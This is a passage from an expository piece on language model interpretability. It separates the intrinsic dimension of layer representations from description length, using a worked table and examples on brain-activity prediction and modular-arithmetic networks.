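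The third explanation fits most of the evidence, including the growth of the peak during training and the higher dimension of nested sentences, but it doesn't exclude the other two. It also fits a comparison with people. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used models' representations of picture captions to predict people's brain activity. The predictions were best in the layers just after the high-dimensional phase, where a model should have worked out the meaning but not yet narrowed it down to a next word. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet shown how restricting a model's middle layers to fewer dimensions would affect its grasp of grammar.

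### Few dimensions, long description

We can mostly resolve the puzzle by separating the description of a shape from the description of the points on it. Suppose we record every coordinate to ten bits and compare two sets of points. The first is a curve made of straight lines joining 1,000 random places inside a three-dimensional cube. The second fills a 100-dimensional cube.

| Set of points | Intrinsic dimension | Bits to describe the shape | Bits to pick out one point |
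|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through 1,000 random places | 1 | about 30,000 | about 19 |
| The whole 100-dimensional cube | 100 | about 200 | 1,000 |

The curve has one dimension, the lowest possible for a continuous shape, but we have to list all the random places to describe it. The cube has 100 dimensions, but a short program describes it completely. If we treat the shape as the model, the third column is L(M) and the last is one point's share of L(D|M). We can't infer the third column from the dimension, but dimension does affect the last column, because doubling the precision of the coordinates adds one bit per point for the curve and 100 for the cube.

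Even Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni's correlation is between dimension and surprisal, which also belongs to L(D|M). A low-dimensional layer may make it possible to specify a passage in few bits, while the weights that produce the layer take billions of bits.

The same can happen in networks that add modulo 113. One network could look up its answers in a stored table, and another could calculate them with the rule. If both then placed the answers around the same circle in one layer, that layer would have the same intrinsic dimension in both networks, although the table takes far more bits to describe than the rule.
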